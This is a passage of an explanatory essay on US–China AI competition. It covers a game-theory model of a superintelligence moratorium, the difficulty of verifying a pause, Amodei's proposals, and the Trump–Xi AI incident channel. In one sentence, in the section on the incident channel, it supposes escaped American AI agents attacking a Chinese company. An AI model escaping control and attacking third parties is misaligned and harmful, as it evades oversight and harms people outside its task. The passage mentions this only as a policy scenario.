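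Qian also answers two worries about China. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but lacks the chips to turn that electricity into AI. Some of its researchers return home, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

The dependence calculation suggests an answer to her question. To pause for 12 months without being overtaken, America needs a lead of 12 months over an independent follower, or six months over one that gets half its progress from America. A government could set the required lead in advance, which would make it harder to keep demanding a larger one. But officials would first have to agree on how much China depends on American models and how small a lead they could accept when the pause ends. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might want to have several months of lead left at that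 point, so Qian is right that better measurements alone won't settle the argument.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

If China slowed down as well, a lead of any size would last longer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in both countries' interest. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, with none. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs everyone *C*. Unlike in the 2013 race model, a catastrophe can be far worse than a rival's victory.

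Depending on these values and on how far apart the countries are, one of four situations results:

| Situation | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Prefers to pause if the follower does | Prefers to pause if the leader does |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

The problem of trust between the two countries is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Preemption is most likely when the countries are almost level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure it would gain anything by racing.

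The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document", because it assumes that China will race if America slows down. A simplified version of the model shows what would make the follower stop. Suppose that the leader pauses, that the follower can win only by racing, and that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Winning a race is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* to the follower, and losing is worth 1 − *W*. The follower pauses if

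*C* > *W*/0.15 − 1

If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1, and the follower pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If *W* is 0.7, the threshold falls to 3.7. So when American officials say that the winner gets everything, they give China a reason to keep racing, if China believes them. The condition doesn't include the size of the gap, which supports the columnist's claim that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of losing control, rather than when it gets fewer chips. A chip shortage makes the follower less likely to win, but in this simplified version it doesn't make the follower want to stop.

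Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite warnings from leading researchers, and polling that found 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence mostly concerns Western researchers and the American public. It is very weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership judges the risk, which determines the follower's choice. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model also assumes that a pause removes all danger, and it does not cover how either country could verify the other's compliance.

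### What another country could check

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, the difficulty of checking compliance could prevent one. The New Indian Express gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei takes the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Such a limit would be harder to check, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is building its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

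Governments could more easily agree on things they can see, such as the number of chips in a building, but chip counts would be a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing if methods were improving quickly. Inspectors inside the companies could learn much more, and Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but finds that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to open their systems to evaluators they chose, neither country is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon.

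Amodei's third step allows for this by setting out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The two countries could start with the lower levels, which both have an interest in keeping even without inspections. The speed limit is at the third level.

### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the September summit, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

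| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua did not use it. Trump uses the term to mean ordinary AI, so the two accounts differ only in the name. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the talks had already begun.

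An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese company and Beijing thought the attack was deliberate. But it does not slow AI development in either country. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and their first SALT arms control agreement came nine years later.

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. But the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of the governance of AI. The plan would require China to cooperate while accepting a permanent shortage of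 chips, which invites that response, whatever its purpose.

In September, Trump and Xi confirmed that they would meet again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 in Miami in December. The next exchange on AI was also set for November, and on the 16th of that month the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the incident channel, citing the fact sheet from September. In his second essay, he still called for working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".
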